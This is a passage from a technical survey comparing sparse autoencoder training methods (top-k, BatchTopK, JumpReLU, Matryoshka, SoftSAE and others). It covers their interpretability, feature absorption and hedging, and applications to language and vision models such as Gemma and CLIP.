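Blind ratings of gated latents give the strongest hint of an improvement. Five raters for Pythia-2.8B and seven for Gemma-7B judged 342 randomly chosen latents from gated and L1-trained autoencoders. They answered whether each latent was interpretable with "yes" (2 points), "maybe" (1) or "no" (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a one-sided p-value of 0.060. That is equivalent to about one latent in 15 changing from "no" to "yes". Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated latents were at least comparable to L1-trained ones but not definitely better. Raters mainly looked for an explanation of each latent's strongest activations, so the scores are less informative about weak ones.

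For the JumpReLU paper, five raters judged 405 latents from 81 autoencoders, 135 for each of the gated, top-k and JumpReLU methods. They saw examples from each latent's full range of activation and decided whether it was mostly monosemantic. The ratings were similar for all three methods, but with 135 latents per method, the study could easily have missed a true difference of around ten percentage points.

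The same paper includes a much larger automated test, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders. The language model Gemini Flash described each latent and then predicted its activations from the description. The correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher on average for JumpReLU than for gated latents, but it varied far more among latents within each method. Latents from an untrained autoencoder had a much lower correlation, though still above zero. Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so the test doesn't show how well the descriptions apply to new text.

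None of these methods produced latents that were clearly easier to interpret than the others. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability directly, but they expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as top-k ones because the designs are so similar. On *CE-Bench* (2025), an automated benchmark, the highest interpretability scores went to top-k and to p-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. The other four methods, including BatchTopK, scored lower.

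A later causal test doesn't clearly favour one method either. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined latents that respond to one particular token and measured how much removing each one changed that token's rank. Across 627 pairs matched by token, the change was 278 places for BatchTopK latents and 196 for latents from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders (p = 0.004). But in a more controlled comparison of 142 pairs, the change was larger for JumpReLU latents, at 311 places, than for ordinary top-k latents, at 200 (p = 0.036). The BatchTopK result may therefore reflect other differences in how the two sets of autoencoders were trained.

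### What each rule assumes about an input

The choice of rule also builds in an assumption about how many features an input contains. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make these assumptions explicit by treating training as a search for the most probable activations. If the sparsity cost is $\lambda R(z)$, minimising the reconstruction error plus this cost is equivalent to assuming, before seeing the input, that

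$$P(z)\propto e^{-\lambda R(z)}$$

With an L1 penalty, $R(z)$ is the sum of the activations, so the probability is a product of separate factors $e^{-\lambda z_i}$. Each latent's strength is independent of the others, and weak activations are more probable than strong ones. From this point of view, shrinkage is a pull towards the strengths that the penalty treats as more likely. With JumpReLU, $R(z)$ is the number of active latents, so each extra latent lowers the probability by the same factor, however strong it is. Top-k and BatchTopK have no penalty, but Lubana and colleagues convert their limits on the number of active latents into the same form:

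| Rule | Number of features in an input | Strength of an active feature |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Can vary | Weak is more probable than strong |
| Top-k | Exactly k | All strengths equally probable |
| BatchTopK | Can vary, but averages k | All strengths equally probable |
| JumpReLU | Can vary, with no set average | All strengths equally probable |

None of these rules accounts for features that tend to occur together. Top-k, for example, treats every set of k latents as equally likely, so it gives "beach" and "sea" the same chance of appearing together as "beach" and "tax law".

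The rules also assume that the number of features follows the same distribution at every position in a text. Lubana and colleagues found evidence against this in two language models. They estimated how many independent ways activations vary at each position, and this number rose steadily through the text. It stayed nearly constant in artificial data designed to have the same statistics at every position.

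This is a more serious problem for top-k than for the other rules. BatchTopK and JumpReLU aren't built on the assumption that later tokens need more latents, but they can still activate more if more scores pass the threshold, while top-k can never activate more than k. Suppose the activations around some point vary in 50 independent ways and k is 32. No single set of 32 decoder directions can reproduce all of that variation, so an accurate autoencoder has to use different sets of latents for inputs that are almost the same. A latent may then switch on or off without any meaningful change in the input.

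Like top-k, BatchTopK also assumes that the largest activations matter most, which Ayonrinde calls the monotonic importance heuristic. This may be wrong when latents have different natural scales, since an activation of 2 could be strong for one latent and weak for another. JumpReLU and gated autoencoders avoid comparing latents by giving each latent its own threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests this is one reason JumpReLU works better than BatchTopK when many latents are active. All of these methods can still miss a weak but important activation.

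### Learning the number for each input

With a threshold, an input gets more latents when more of its scores are high. Several latents that represent nearly the same thing may all score high, so the number of active latents isn't necessarily a good measure of how much the input contains. Two later methods separately estimate how many latents each input should get.

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) sets k, the number of active latents, according to the complexity of the text. GPT-4.1-mini rated texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. Yao and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict these ratings from a language model's activations, with a correlation of 0.72 on Pythia-70M, and used a formula to convert the predictions into values of k between 20 and 320. The resulting autoencoders reconstructed activations better than seven other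 types at equal sparsity. But they were trained on only the last token of each of 250,000 texts, or about 15 activation vectors per latent, so the advantage may not hold with ordinary amounts of data. The only evidence that the latents are more interpretable is a few examples.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, learn the number from the reconstruction task itself, without complexity ratings. A small network with one hidden layer reads the activation vector and outputs

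$$\hat{k}=\sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x))\cdot k_{\max}$$

where σ squeezes the network's output into the range from 0 to 1, and $k_{\max}$ is twice the desired average. The autoencoder then keeps about $\hat{k}$ latents for that input.

Ordinary top-k selection can't train this small network, because a slight change in $\hat{k}$ usually leaves the selected latents the same. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore multiplies each activation by a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $\hat{k}$. If $\hat{k}$ is 2.4, for example, the weights might be 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.02. A slight increase in $\hat{k}$ raises the weights, so gradient descent can train the network.

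The method also needs a limit on the average, or the network could lower the error by activating everything. The loss therefore includes the cost

$$S=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}]-k)}\big)$$

which is close to zero when the average $\hat{k}$ is well below the target k, and rises almost in proportion to the excess above it. One input can therefore use many latents if others use few.

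With soft weights, a latent with a tiny weight can still carry information to the decoder, so the autoencoder may be less sparse than $\hat{k}$ suggests. Stępień and colleagues froze the small network for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 training steps on Gemma 2 2B and switched to ordinary top-k selection, with $\hat{k}$ rounded to a whole number. They used the same selection after training.

They compared SoftSAE with top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, all with 16,384 latents. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input. In the results below, absorption means that a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over, so lower scores are better. Cue removal measures whether deleting two latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier. Targeted removal measures whether deleting ten latents disables the classifier for one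 concept without harming the others. Higher scores are better for both removal measures.

| Target k | Method | L0 | Explained variance | Absorption | Cue removal | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Top-k | 80.0 | 0.882 | 0.159 | 0.101 | 0.026 |
| 80 | BatchTopK | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.023 |
| 80 | Matryoshka | 75.0 | 0.869 | 0.015 | 0.203 | 0.065 |
| 80 | SoftSAE | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
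| 320 | Top-k | 320.0 | 0.927 | 0.048 | 0.131 | 0.174 |
| 320 | BatchTopK | 302.3 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0.145 | 0.062 |
| 320 | Matryoshka | 297.3 | 0.914 | 0.110 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
| 320 | SoftSAE | 302.4 | 0.920 | 0.029 | 0.178 | 0.250 |

Learning the number of latents did not improve reconstruction. SoftSAE explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK at all five values of k tested, including those where the two had almost the same L0. SoftSAE had less absorption than top-k or BatchTopK at every target except k = 20, where top-k did better. It scored higher than both on the removal tests at k = 320, but at k = 80 it had the lowest score of the four methods on each test. Stępień and colleagues give one value per setting without a measure of uncertainty, so the smaller differences may be noise. They did not compare SoftSAE with JumpReLU or have anyone rate how interpretable its latents were.

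The learned number seems to vary with the content of an input. In a separate experiment on image vectors from the vision model CLIP, pictures of a single bird on a plain background had some of the lowest values of $\hat{k}$, while pictures with text or several objects had the highest. Covering parts of a complex picture with black rectangles lowered $\hat{k}$, but blurring those parts or filling them in to match the background lowered it more, apparently because the rectangles' sharp artificial edges counted as content.

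Training on Gemma 2 2B took about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for the other methods. The soft selection step becomes a bottleneck at widths such as 65,536, which is only half the width of the autoencoders in the JumpReLU comparison.

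## Feature absorption and nested dictionaries, from late 2024

The newer autoencoders' main advantage is more accurate reconstruction at equal L0, but an autoencoder can also improve on this measure by making its features worse. When one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the autoencoder uses the fewest active latents if the "pig" latent represents both features and the "mammal" latent doesn't fire on pigs.

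### Why sparsity produces gaps

Suppose a language model represents "mammal" and "pig" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. A word for any other mammal activates only the mammal direction, while "pig" activates both. An autoencoder with two latents can reproduce all these inputs exactly in two ways:

| | Latent 1 fires on | Latent 1 adds | Latent 2 fires on | Latent 2 adds | Active on a pig |
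|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | All mammals | mammal | Pigs | pig | 2 |
| Absorption | Mammals except pigs | mammal | Pigs | mammal + pig | 1 |

The second way activates one fewer latent for each pig. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general feature's direction. Someone looking at examples for latent 1 would see dogs, whales and bats and reasonably label it "mammal", even though it doesn't activate on pigs.

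Top-k training has no sparsity penalty, but it favours absorption just as strongly. Suppose k = 2 and the text also activates a third feature, "field", with the same strength. Without absorption, three latents would need to be active, so top-k drops one and the squared error is 1. With absorption, two latents reproduce the input exactly. A researcher comparing the two autoencoders at equal L0 would choose the one with absorption.

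For the L1 penalty, Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss. Write $m$ and $p$ for the two directions, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

$$W_{\mathrm{enc},1}=m-\delta p \qquad W_{\mathrm{dec},2}=p+\delta m$$

The other two weights stay at $W_{\mathrm{dec},1}=m$ and $W_{\mathrm{enc},2}=p$. On a pig, latent 1 has the activation 1 − δ and latent 2 has the activation 1, so the reconstruction is

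$$(1-\delta)\,m+(p+\delta m)=m+p$$

This is exact for every δ, but the activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption. In the proof, the second decoder direction can become longer than 1. Absorption also lowers the penalty when the length is fixed at 1, for the same reason that an L1 penalty favours merging features that often occur together.

Training on artificial data gave the same result. An L1-trained autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features when they were independent and at right angles to each other. When Chanin and colleagues changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair, and the other two latents stayed correct. A BatchTopK autoencoder with k = 2, trained on 12 features, also showed clear absorption. Superposition can't explain the absorption here, because the features' directions didn't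 overlap.

Absorption can also be partial. A latent that adds "mammal + pig" always adds the two in the same proportion, so it can't represent changes in their relative strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, the general feature's own latent still fired weakly to correct for this. Its activation was 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone, but only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present at equal strength.

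### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in real language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a general property with known cases. They chose the first letter of a word. Every word implies its first letter, just as "pig" implies "mammal", and the correct answers are easy to generate. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. Most of their tests used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The measurement works like this:

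1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word. If the probe recognises the letter, the information is present.
2. Find the autoencoder's main latents for that letter.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents fires.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the right letter, relative to the wrong ones.
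5. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Removing it sharply lowered the model's score for S, but had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first took the probe's direction out of it. The model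 was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that people would have labelled with the word's meaning.

Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. It became more common with greater width and with fewer active latents. Both trends fit the pig example, because a wider autoencoder has more specific latents available, and a tighter limit on active latents increases the benefit of saving each activation. Changing the sparsity didn't give a reliable first-letter detector, and none of the autoencoders matched the linear probe. Those with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

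The measured rate probably understates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the original word no longer affects the answer. On the other hand, spelling is an unusual property with very many specific cases, so the rates may not carry over to features such as deception. Absorption would matter most for such features, because a monitor that relied on one latent could miss deceptive text that activates a more specific one.

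### Splitting, and latents made of other latents

Absorption differs from feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace a general one as the autoencoder gets wider. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a wider autoencoder. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". A classifier using both had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than one using only the better latent, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

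This kind of split is fairly harmless because a person can find both halves and see what each covers. With absorption, the general latent remains and looks complete, so people have no reason to look for the exceptions.

To study what else changes with width, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added latents from a wider autoencoder one at a time to a narrower one. Some lowered the reconstruction error because they added information the narrower autoencoder had been missing, while others raised it because they repeated information it already had. Some of the repeated latents each resembled several latents in the narrower autoencoder, which suggested that they were combinations.

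To decompose such latents, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder whose inputs are the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. It expresses each latent's direction as a sum of a small number of more basic directions. For example, it decomposed an "Einstein" latent from an autoencoder for GPT-2 small into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These directions resembled latents in narrower autoencoders.

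Sparsity favours such combinations even when neither property implies the other. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine latents can have one for each pairing, which is sparser because only one activates at a time, but leaves it without a latent for blue.

The Einstein result is weaker evidence of a fault. A language model might well have a specific feature for Einstein whose direction lies near those for science and Germany, and a meta-autoencoder would decompose it in the same way. The parts also depend on the meta-autoencoder's width and sparsity, so there is no better reason to treat them as the basic units. Leask and colleagues advised researchers to try several widths and use whichever suits the task.

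### The Matryoshka method

Training several autoencoders and choosing between them is expensive, and none of them has both the reliable general latents of a narrow autoencoder and the detail of a wide one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead nested several autoencoders inside one, like Russian dolls. An autoencoder's set of latents is often called its dictionary, so these are nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, with 65,536 latents, each training step works as follows:

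1. Compute the scores of all the latents, and apply BatchTopK once to the whole set.
2. Reconstruct the input from the surviving latents among the first 2,048.
3. Make four more reconstructions in the same way, from the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.
4. Add the squared errors of all five reconstructions, plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

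Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of five group sizes, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. After training, the autoencoder uses all its latents together.

In the pig example, suppose latent 1 forms the first group and both latents form the second. The squared errors on a pig are then:

| | Latent 1 alone | Both latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
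| Absorption | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If latent 1 doesn't fire on pigs, the first group reconstructs nothing when the input is a pig, and the second group can't reduce the first group's loss. That loss is therefore lower if latent 1 fires on every mammal.

Absorption can still lower the total loss in some cases, because it frees one activation slot in the batch, and BatchTopK gives that slot to the strongest activation it would otherwise have dropped. If that activation has a strength of 0.5 and belongs to a latent in the outer group, using it lowers the error by about 0.25, which is less than the extra 1 that absorption adds. If its strength were above 1, absorption would lower the total loss. The nesting also protects a general latent only against latents in later groups. If the mammal and pig latents are in the same group, the input is reconstructed exactly at every level with or without absorption,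 and the incentive to absorb is as strong as before.

### What the nested groups changed

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data in which each child feature could occur only if its parent did. They compared an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with a Matryoshka version that used random group sizes. Both had an L1 penalty and 20 latents, the same as the number of true features. In the ordinary autoencoder, latents for parent features stopped firing when a child feature was present. In the Matryoshka version they kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true features with little overlap.

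They found the same contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". At 1,000 latents, the female-word latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had separate latents for both names and a general latent that still fired on them.

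The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared Matryoshka autoencoders with six other types. At an average of 40 active latents, the comparison with ordinary BatchTopK gave these results:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The small loss in reconstruction is expected, because feature absorption is efficient and Matryoshka autoencoders rely less on it. At higher L0, the language model's predictions were still about as good with Matryoshka reconstructions as with the others. Training took about 50% longer.

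Matryoshka autoencoders also did much better on the two removal tests that Stępień and colleagues later used for SoftSAE. Meta-autoencoders explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK decoder directions but only 42% in Matryoshka ones, so the Matryoshka latents had less in common with one another. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka scores improved or held steady on nearly all measures, while the scores of other types often fell.

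However, the latents were no easier to describe than BatchTopK latents. The two scored about the same in an automatic test of 1,000 latents with explanations by GPT-4o-mini. The new latents cover concepts more completely and separate them more cleanly, but such a score can easily miss this, since "mammal except pigs" looks as clear as "mammal" in a list of examples.

On models trained to play chess and Othello, Matryoshka autoencoders were no better than other types, and they were somewhat worse with many active latents. Their lead in Stępień and colleagues' absorption scores also disappeared at k = 320, so the advantage may depend on a fairly tight limit on active latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained one Matryoshka autoencoder at each sparsity level in their main experiment, so the variation between seeds is unknown, though the gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is large.

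They also varied the design in shorter runs, where better reconstruction mostly came with more absorption. Using three groups instead of five improved the language model's predictions but increased absorption. Using ten groups slightly reduced absorption but worsened the predictions and the explanation scores. Weighting each group's loss by its number of new latents made the predictions as good as with ordinary BatchTopK, but increased absorption.

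### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features together. The inner groups of a Matryoshka autoencoder have this weakness because each is in effect a narrow autoencoder.

Suppose there is room for only one latent, and one mammal in five is a pig. If the latent's encoder and decoder both point along "mammal", the squared error is 1 on pigs and 0 on other mammals, an average of 0.20. If they tilt slightly towards "pig", to 0.97 mammal + 0.23 pig, the error rises to 0.05 on other mammals but falls to 0.55 on pigs, an average of 0.15. Training therefore pushes the latent towards the mixed direction, although it represents neither feature correctly. Chanin and colleagues trained a latent in an experiment with the same proportions, and it contained the second feature at about a quarter of the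 strength of the first, almost exactly this mixture.

They call this feature hedging. Its cause is the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity, so the two problems respond to width in opposite ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Required relation | One feature implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
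| Effect on the general latent | Stops firing on some cases | Mixes in part of another feature |
| Greater width | Makes it worse | Makes it better |

Hedging also occurs when two features tend not to occur together. The latent then contains a negative component of the missing feature. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help in that case or when one feature implied the other. It did help when the features were only loosely associated, because a latent that mixes in the second feature also fires when that feature occurs alone, which adds to the penalty.

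Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by training an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, adding 64 latents and training it on another 250 million. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that had no latent of its own, that direction should change once a new latent represents the feature. They measured this change relative to a copy that received the same extra training without new latents, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder direction lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

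On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe at widths of 4,096 and below, but some remained even at 65,536. BatchTopK autoencoders appeared to hedge more than L1-trained ones, possibly because they lack the penalty that discourages loose associations. Reconstruction scores don't measure this disadvantage of top-k methods.

Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the "pig" feature to the encoder of the general "mammal" latent, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. On artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents.

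On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five groups and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inward, with ten seeds for each constant. A constant of about 0.75 gave better results on sparse probing, feature splitting and the targeted-removal test than either ordinary or standard Matryoshka training, and absorption stayed low. The cue-removal test, which is meant to measure much the same thing as targeted removal, gave better results at higher constants, and they could not fully explain why.

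This doesn't contradict the poor results Bussmann and colleagues had with unequal weights. With five groups, their scheme would give the innermost group about a seventeenth of the outermost group's weight, while a constant of 0.75 gives it almost a third. No single set of weights can balance the two faults for every latent, because the right balance depends on how often each pair of features occurs together.

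### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used the method in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of autoencoders and related tools released in December 2025. The collection covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its autoencoders combine Matryoshka training with JumpReLU thresholds, so the nested losses don't depend on the BatchTopK rule.

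When it announced Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind said Matryoshka training helped autoencoders detect more useful concepts and resolved certain flaws found in the first Gemma Scope. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes one practical use of the method but doesn't argue for choosing it. Models that span several layers take a lot of compute to train, so the team initialized them with the first latents of each single-layer autoencoder, skipping latents from later layers that closely matched ones already chosen. Within an autoencoder, the early latents also fired considerably more often than the later ones, as one would expect if they represent general features, though the order was not strict.

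The collection also addresses latents that fire very often, a problem in earlier JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on these latents, and a strong penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They evaluated reconstruction, firing frequency and automatic interpretability scores, but not absorption. They list whether Matryoshka autoencoders resolve feature splitting as an open problem.

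## Top-k on InceptionV1 and other vision models, from 2025

Most tests of the newer autoencoders have used language models. In 2025, Matthew Bozoukov used top-k autoencoders on InceptionV1 in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the CVPR computer vision conference. The paper covers layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which come directly after the early layers in Gorton's 2024 study.

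### What the branches of InceptionV1 contain

Bozoukov wanted to know whether the parallel branches of these layers specialise in different features. Gorton had found that many latents spread across branches, so Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on a whole layer, with 16 latents per neuron and k = 32. Each autoencoder trained on about a billion activation vectors, taken from the ten positions in each photograph with the largest activations. Using only these positions saves computation because most positions show background, but the autoencoder has little chance to learn properties that produce only weak activations.

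To locate a latent, Bozoukov measured what share of its norm (its total length) fell on the neurons of each branch. The typical latents were:

| Layer | Branch | Typical latents |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | 5×5 | Complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b | 5×5 | Animals facing left or right, or on one side of the picture |
| mixed4c | 5×5 | A mixture of animal poses and more general animal features |
| mixed4d | 5×5 | Animal parts and particular species |
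| mixed4d | 1×1 | Colours |
| mixed4e | 5×5 | Particular species |

In mixed4d, the latents for animal parts had about 40% to 60% of their norm in the 5×5 branch, which supplies only 64 of the layer's 528 neurons (12%). The norm is therefore concentrated in that branch, but Bozoukov calls this share a majority, which is too strong for the lower values.

Bozoukov also traced a small circuit, a chain of connected features. Latents for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a latent for animal faces in mixed4c. That latent feeds latents for fluffy white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. To find these connections, Bozoukov removed one activation, found the activation in the next layer that changed most, and picked the latent whose direction matched it best. This is only one chain, so such connections may not be typical.

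The study shows that top-k autoencoders find readable latents in these layers, but it can't show that the top-k rule made them more readable. It has no L1-trained autoencoder for comparison, and it reports neither an interpretability score nor the reconstruction error. Bozoukov chose top-k to avoid dead latents but doesn't report how many latents were dead. The high rates the paper cites come from language-model autoencoders with millions of latents. The autoencoders in this study have roughly 8,000 to 13,000, so dead latents may have been a small problem to begin with.

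Gorton's 2024 blog post on mixed5b, the last Inception block before the classifier's output, is the nearest comparison. According to Bozoukov's summary, Gorton had already used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in the layer's polysemantic neurons, and a circuit connecting it to mixed5a. The two results can't be used to judge which method is better, because they come from different layers. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes the representations in mixed5b as higher-level and therefore cleaner.

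Bozoukov kept the encoder tied to the transpose of the decoder throughout training, whereas Gao and colleagues only initialized it that way. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the second is present, at strength 1. A tied latent for the first feature gets a score of 0.6, even though that feature is absent. A free encoder could learn the row (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Tying the weights rules out this correction, but it may also help prevent full absorption, which in Chanin and colleagues' pig example requires the "mammal" latent's encoder row to differ from its decoder direction. Bozoukov did not test either effect.

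### Monosemanticity scores on CLIP

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, offer the numbers that Bozoukov's study lacks. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with an average of 20 active latents per image. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images are that activate a latent:

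$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of two images according to another vision model, DINOv2. Suppose a latent has activations of 1, 1 and 0.5 on three images. If the first two have a similarity of 0.8 and the other pairs 0.2, the score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.5. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, which couldn't produce the reported scores near 1 for latents that rarely fire.)

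As a check on the score against human judgment, people saw the top 16 images for each of two neurons or latents and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such comparisons, the majority of three raters agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed most.

The results for CLIP's last layer were:

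| Latents per neuron | Method | Best score | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BatchTopK | 0.57 | 0.12 | 70.1% |
| 1 | Matryoshka | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 4 | BatchTopK | 0.78 | 0.19 | 77.1% |
| 4 | Matryoshka | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| 16 | BatchTopK | 0.85 | 0.16 | 78.6% |
| 16 | Matryoshka | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| 64 | BatchTopK | 1.00 | 0.13 | 79.1% |
| 64 | Matryoshka | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

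Pach and colleagues emphasise the best scores, which are a poor guide to a typical latent. The widest autoencoders have about 49,000 latents, and a latent that fires on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. On average, Matryoshka training scored 0.03 or 0.04 higher at most widths and no higher at the largest. That difference is well within the range where people could barely tell two latents apart. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a smaller CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the two methods' averages for this layer were never more than 0.02 apart. The same was true for the last layer of SigLIP, a similar model.

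CLIP's own neurons averaged 0.01, but the comparison is unfair. A neuron can take positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an unremarkable image may have an activation of about 0.5. The score then averages over nearly every pair of images, however similar the images that activate the neuron most strongly are. Sparse latents avoid this because they are exactly zero on most images. In a series of Matryoshka autoencoders, the average score fell from 0.37 with one active latent to 0.07 with 50, while variance explained rose from 31% to 75%. The same averaging may contribute to this fall in score, since latents are zero on fewer images when more can be active.

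Pach and colleagues also found some causal evidence using LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, forced one latent to a high value and asked for one word describing what the image showed. For each of 1,000 latents, they compared the answer with the images that most activate that latent. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. A random class name would score 0.185 and a correct one 0.283. They ran this experiment only with a Matryoshka autoencoder, so the result doesn't help to choose between methods.

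### Adding a penalty back to top-k

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tested whether top-k training leaves latents less selective than they could be. Latents that narrowly miss the cut get no gradient, so nothing pushes their scores down. Writing $a$ for the activations before the cut and $z$ for those after it, the paper tries two penalties:

$$R_1=\|a-z\|_1 \qquad\qquad R_2=\frac{\|a\|_1}{\|a\|_2}$$

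Suppose the activations are 5, 4, 3 and 1, and k is 2. The first penalty is the sum of the activations outside the top k, 3 + 1 = 4. It leaves out the two largest activations, so it avoids the shrinkage that an ordinary L1 penalty causes. The second penalty is the L1 norm divided by the L2 norm, 13/7.14 = 1.82, and it would fall to 1.41 if the 3 and 1 became zero. Doubling every activation doesn't change this ratio. Both penalties apply only to latents that are in the top k for at least one image in the batch. Otherwise they would push unused latents towards zero with nothing to counteract it, and more would die.

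The experiment compared otherwise identical autoencoders with 8,192 latents, using three seeds per setting, on CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images. These are the average results on ImageNet at k = 32, where class purity is the share of a latent's firings that come from its most common class:

| Model | Measure | Plain top-k | With $R_1$ | With $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
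| CLIP | Monosemanticity | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP | Class purity | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
| SigLIP2 | Monosemanticity | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2 | Class purity | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
| ViT | Monosemanticity | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| ViT | Class purity | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |

The first penalty raised both measures in every setting, including at k = 64 and 128, and left reconstruction almost unchanged. The gain was large for the ViT and slight for SigLIP2. The second penalty had smaller effects on the latents but often improved reconstruction, raising variance explained for the ViT from 77.6% to 80.0%.

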